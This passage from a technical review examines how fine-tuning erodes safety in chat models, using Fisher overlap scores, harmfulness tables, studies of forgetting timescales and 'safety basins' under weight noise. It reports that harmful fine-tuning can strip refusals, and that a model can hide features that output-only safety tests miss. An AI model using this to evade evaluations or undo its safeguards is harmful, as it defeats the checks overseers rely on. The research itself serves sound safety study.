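The experiments support parts of the theory but do not test its central mechanism. To check for low-rank sensitivity, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 numbers, and built an approximate Fisher matrix. Its eigenvalues fell off sharply, but if each answer contributed one gradient, at most 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues could be nonzero, so some of the fall-off was guaranteed.

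They then fine-tuned two small chat models on several datasets. Another language model scored the chat models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives some of the results.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
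| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The mathematics problems made Qwen much more harmful but barely affected Llama, so the effect of a dataset depends heavily on the base model. The table shows no increase in harmfulness for Llama after LoRA training on the summaries or the mathematics problems, although Springer and colleagues state that every kind of fine-tuning increased it. This result also counts against the idea that safety loss is unavoidable.

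One way to try to predict harm is to compute an overlap score, essentially τᵀFτ, from the Fisher matrix F and the finished weight change τ. With full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for most of the harmful datasets than for the benign ones. But a set of 100 ordinary instructions, selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples, raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70 even though its score didn't stand out. With LoRA, the score didn't track harmfulness clearly for either model.

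The score uses only first derivatives of the logits at the base weights, so where it works, it mildly supports a first-order description of the outputs. It doesn't test the fourth-power law, because that would require measuring safety at several times early in training. It also doesn't test curvature coupling, because computing Gg for these models required too much computation. The score depends on the finished weight change, so it can be used only after training, though it can be used before a safety evaluation.

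### Features that change during training

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failure of linearity. It compares when real and linearized transformers trained on the same data stopped producing a behaviour.

Luo and colleagues trained transformers with 12.6 million weights on sequences from an artificial grammar. A root symbol expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and after four rounds the result is a sequence of 16 tokens. Every symbol has several alternative expansions, or rules, which the grammar uses equally often. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformers on sequences that used only half of the rules at each level. The deleted rules were absent from the fine-tuning data but were never explicitly penalized.

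The share of deleted rules in the real transformer's output soon fell from about half to nearly zero. The lowest-level rules, which govern neighbouring tokens, disappeared first, and those at the root disappeared last. The time this took at level ℓ was proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept for each symbol. With three rules kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below.

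The linearized transformer matched this timing only for the lowest-level rules. In grammars with 6, 8 and 10 rules per symbol, it was slower to stop using the deleted rules at every higher level. This makes sense because a model can change its predictions about neighbouring tokens by reweighting features it already has. Higher-level rules depend on combinations of hidden symbols, and the real network seems to change how it uses these rules by adapting its features.

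Luo and colleagues compared linear fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning, so their result concerns how training unfolds. They didn't put the real model's finished task vector into the linearized model. The effect of that vector is what matters for blending, and it could still be nearly linear even if the linearized model would have taken much longer to find the vector. The result does show that a kernel computed at the base weights can predict the easy part of fine-tuning correctly and the rest badly, so someone who tested only the lowest-level rules would conclude that the tangent regime held.

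### Behaviour goes first, representations later

Luo and colleagues also tracked whether the model could still interpret the rules it no longer generated. They replaced a kept rule in the context with a deleted rule of the same meaning and compared the model's internal representations. The representations stayed nearly identical long after the model had stopped generating deleted rules. The model could also still use a context written with deleted rules to predict a continuation written with kept ones. Both the similarity and this ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

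Lowering the learning rate η slowed both kinds of forgetting, but it slowed the decay of the representations more than the loss of the behaviour. The number of steps until the behaviour disappeared was proportional to 1/η, while the number until the representations decayed was proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore makes the behaviour take 10 times as many steps to disappear and the representations 100 times as many to decay.

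Adam's step size explains the difference, because each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. Moving a weight a distance D takes D/η steps if they all point the same way, but (D/η)² steps if their directions are random, since the weight then typically moves only η√t in t steps. This scaling suggests that a steady gradient suppresses the behaviour, while accumulated noise gradually degrades the representations. Late in training, the distance from the base weights did grow roughly as √t.

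To check whether continued suppression caused the representations to decay, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The rate of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed just as before, so continued suppression was not the cause.

Pulling the weights back towards their base values at every step barely changed how quickly the behaviour disappeared. But a strong enough pull limited the late drift and preserved the representations for the whole run. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, could make the representations decay sooner. Some of the benefit of staying close to the base weights may therefore come from limiting noise, whether or not the network is linear there.

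Random movement of the weights changes a linearized model's outputs too, through J(x)τ, so the slow decay alone is not evidence of nonlinearity. Luo and colleagues compared the real and linearized models only on generation and only for the first 100,000 steps, while their longest ordinary runs lasted 10 million steps.

A similar separation appeared in a model with 34 million weights, trained on documents that mixed English and French. After further training on English alone, the model stopped generating French well before step 100, but its ability to represent French broke down only after about step 100. This ability was measured by comparing the model's representations of normal French sentences with those of the same sentences in scrambled word order. The two became more alike as the model lost the language. English and Turkish gave consistent results. In two Qwen models for writing code,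 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the separation appeared only in limited cases.

These experiments show that a model can stop producing certain outputs while keeping the features behind them. A safety evaluation that measures only outputs can't distinguish such a model from one that has lost the features. The experiments all used supervised training on narrower data, so they don't show how preference training behaves.

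### Safety basins

Safety can also disappear abruptly as the weights change. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scaled the noise so that a strength of 0.1 changed each layer by 10% of its norm. They then counted how many of 80 harmful requests each model failed to refuse.

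The models stayed about as safe as before up to a certain amount of noise added to their weights, and beyond that safety collapsed almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin. Scores on knowledge questions peaked at the original weights and declined gradually, so the researchers concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, later found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well. They attribute the disagreement with earlier capability tests to scoring. They marked each answer the models wrote as right or wrong, whereas they say the earlier tests used likelihoods. When they switched to likelihoods, the basins disappeared and the scores changed smoothly.

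This is expected if thresholds caused the abruptness. Peng and colleagues used deterministic decoding and searched each answer for refusal phrases, so every request counted as either refused or not. Suppose a refusal leads the alternative by 10 logits on average, and noise reduces that lead by 20 times the noise strength. The failure rate then depends on how much the lead varies between prompts, as the next table shows for two normal distributions.

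| Noise strength | Failures (%), standard deviation 1 | Failures (%), standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | almost 0 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 98 | 69 |
| 0.7 | almost 100 | 84 |

The logits change linearly in both columns, but the refusal rate drops abruptly in the first and gradually in the second. An abrupt drop therefore requires only that refusals have similar logit leads across the tested prompts, which is plausible for a set of openly harmful requests that a model refuses in much the same way.

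*AsFT* (2025) also uses a threshold, formally defining the basin as the region, within set limits on the noise, where the rate of unsafe answers stays below a chosen value. By this definition, any model that starts below that value and gets worse continuously has a basin, however gradual the decline.

Chen and colleagues argue that thresholds are not the whole explanation. Even with deterministic decoding, noise inside the basin often changed the wording of an answer while the final result stayed correct, so the model's token choices aren't fixed there. But the correct result's lead over a wrong one could still be shrinking gradually, so this doesn't rule out a threshold on the result itself.

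It is harder to explain with linear logits why safety fails on both sides of a basin. If a model has only two options, and noise in one direction lowers a refusal's lead, the opposite noise must raise it. With thousands of possible tokens, a different competitor could overtake the refusal on each side, but it would often be an arbitrary word, and Peng and colleagues report that the unsafe models still wrote fluently. S-curves can therefore explain why the walls are steep, but the two-sided shape suggests that curvature in the logits matters for noise this large.

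### Why the direction matters more than the distance

The noise in these experiments is far larger than a typical fine-tuning update. A strength of 0.5 is 250 times the 0.2% change that Li and colleagues found in three Llama models. The shape of a basin's wall is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is linear over the small weight change made by alignment.

A basin also gives little protection against changes in particular directions. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples, and its failure rate on 520 harmful requests rose from 0.2% to 95.4%. When they added 100 examples of safe behaviour to the training data, the model stayed safe. They describe the first model as having left the basin and the second as still inside it.

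Chen and colleagues compared directions more systematically in Qwen2.5-7B by rescaling each one to the same length as random noise. Moving the weights along the difference between two official versions of the model affected safety much as random noise did. The basin was narrower along the change from training on general instructions. Safety collapsed quickly along the change from training on harmful examples, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact. Even the smallest step they tested along the worst direction they could find destroyed every ability.

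They also prove a guarantee for all directions. If a model keeps a safety score of p on average when noise of standard deviation s is added to every weight, then after the weights move a distance d, the noisy version of the new model scores at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they established p = 0.9 at s = 0.003. With these values, the guaranteed score has already fallen to 50% at a distance of 0.004. The preference training of Zephyr-7B, with a typical change of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per weight, covers a distance of roughly 0.5. The theorem is correct, but it guarantees almost nothing about real fine-tuning.

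The same numbers show how much the direction matters. Random noise of 0.003 per weight moves a model of this size a distance of about 250 and leaves it mostly safe, while the guarantee for the worst direction holds only up to a distance of 0.004. In the tangent regime, this is because a random direction is almost orthogonal to any one logit's gradient, so most of its length has no effect on that logit. Fine-tuning follows gradients, so it can change the logits a great deal over a short distance.

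The basin also depends on how the model was trained. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured basins in a Qwen2.5-7B chat model after four kinds of fine-tuning. It used a score from Peng and colleagues, the average share of refusals under random noise. The paper's own curvature-aware method scored highest, at 56.1, and the model became unsafe more slowly as the noise increased. This is evidence about robustness to random noise, but fine-tuning directions are not random, so a wide basin doesn't ensure that the next update will be safe.
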